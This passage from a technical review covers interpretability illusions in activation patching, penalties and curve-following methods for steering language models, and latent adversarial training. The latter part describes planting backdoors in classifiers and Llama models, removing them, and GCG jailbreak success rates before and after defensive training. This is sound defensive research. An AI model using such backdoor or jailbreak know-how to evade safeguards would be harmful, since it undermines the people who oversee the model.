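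For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction learned this way may just force one particular answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which tested on new names and sentence templates.

Wu and colleagues also use the copying network to argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. They take the direction of the third hidden number, which does carry x, and remove its disconnected component. They calculate that patching along the remainder has only 20% of the original effect. But the remainder is shorter than the original direction, and they don't rescale it to length 1. With rescaling, it has the full effect, but so does the remainder of the misleading direction. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in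 a network this simple.

The disagreement is partly about which units an explanation should use. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the copying network's coordinates makes the misleading direction the one that carries x. They also accept that the feed-forward part of GPT-2 could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and that the patch changes only one of them. They think this is unlikely because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. That result makes it hard to believe that the search found something the layer had learned, although it doesn't rule out real signals in other layers.

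### Keeping edits close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the search for directions. For each edit, they collect natural activations that already have the properties the edit is meant to produce, and average them. The penalty rises as the edited activation ĥ moves away from this average h*:

penalty = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*),

where the cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The search then minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and its usual loss.

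On a Llama-based model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the patches less accurate. On artificial data with ten classes, Grant and colleagues replaced the usual loss with a version of the penalty. The earth mover's distance along the relevant features fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions learned this way also worked better on groups of classes the search had not used. Across 30 searches, differences in divergence explained 73% of the variation in accuracy.

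The penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues don't claim that it eliminates dormant pathways. The penalty also pulls edited activations towards an average, which may be unnatural if the activations lie on a curve or in separate clusters.

### Steering along a curve

When natural activations follow a curve, steering along a curve fitted to them avoids this problem. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with steering in a straight line.

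The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activations at a late layer for each correct answer. The seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week, so the circle is a fair simplification of a real model's activations. Months also formed a loop, while letters and ages formed open curves. They fitted a smooth curve through each set of averages.

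They then moved the activation from one average to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the most probable answer went through the days in order. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that weren't neighbours, and near the midpoint, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day.

To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers fitted another curve to the model's answer probabilities on unedited prompts. At each step, they calculated the distance from the steered probabilities p to the nearest point q on this curve,

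distance = −log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …),

and combined the distances over the whole path. Lower totals mean more natural outputs.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the total was 2.8 times lower along the curve. Both paths begin and end at the same activations, so the curve's advantage is entirely at the points in between. This matters because people who steer a model usually choose how far to push it and may stop partway.

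Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the answer probabilities follow their natural curve. The resulting paths were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were. In the search for evil twins, by contrast, matching a model's natural responses usually led to unreadable prompts. But Wurgaft and colleagues had confined their activation search to the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most, which excluded many unnatural solutions.

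The approach also worked in two dimensions. The researchers gave the model random walks on a grid whose squares were arbitrary words. Steering along a fitted surface changed the horizontal position while leaving the vertical position almost unchanged. In a separate network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, straight-line steering produced blurred or ambiguous images of the car, while steering along the curve moved it smoothly uphill.

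The researchers fitted the curves and surfaces using the known structure of all these tasks. The language tasks also involve only the next token. Nobody knows whether a concept such as refusal has a similar curve, or how to find one without knowing the order of its points in advance.

### Training against perturbed activations

Unnatural activations make it harder to explain a model, but they may be useful in training. Latent adversarial training searches for small changes to a model's activations that make it fail, then trains the model to respond correctly despite them. Distributional Adversarial Training uses shifted embeddings to apply the same idea before the first layer.

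Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into the layers f before the change and the layers g after it. The training objective is

minimise over the weights: Σᵢ max L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

For each training input xᵢ with correct answer yᵢ, the inner search finds the change δᵢ, of length at most ε, that raises the loss L the most. Ordinary adversarial training has the same objective, except that δᵢ changes the input instead of the activations.

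Casper and colleagues want to prevent failures whose triggers the developers don't know, such as a backdoor that responds to a secret phrase, rather than to stop attackers who can edit activations. Searching all possible prompts for that phrase is hopeless, but a small change to an inner layer might produce the same harmful response without the phrase. The search for such a change can also follow the gradient directly, as it can for soft prompts.

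Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in an ImageNet classifier, then trained it further on clean images. They used a combined measure of accuracy on ordinary images and resistance to 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Latent training improved this measure 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. The advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a patch in the image, but only 1.5% for those triggered by a natural feature. For a text classifier, the advantages were about 1%.

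In text generation with Llama 2 7B, latent training removed backdoors better on one dataset and worse on another. With some settings, both kinds of training made a backdoor more entrenched. Casper and colleagues also found that latent training was sensitive to the choice of layer.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version of latent adversarial training. Its inner search optimises changes to make a particular harmful answer more likely, rather than any wrong answer, and it perturbs four layers instead of one. They combined it with training on refusals and on shifted embeddings.

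For Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate was 20% before this training, 4% after refusal training alone and 1% after the combined training. The MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. These figures don't separate the effect of the inner layers from that of the shifted embeddings. On Llama 2 7B, the combined method matched or beat a method that trains on GCG strings in all but one measure, and it used over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

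Much of this training may be wasted on activations that no prompt can produce. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs can't reach every internal state, but they see this as an advantage. If developers can't predict which inputs will cause trouble, training on a larger set of states may cover some of those inputs too. They also clip each activation to the range of values in the current batch, to keep the search out of irrelevant regions. However, most combinations of values within those ranges may still be unnatural.

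The GCG results support the reply, since resistance to perturbed activations carried over to token strings that the combined training had not used. A larger set still leaves gaps, because the changes stay within a fixed distance of the training prompts' activations, and a very different prompt may produce activations much farther away. Hu and colleagues found such a gap when they tested a model trained on shifted embeddings against prompts written by a diffusion model.
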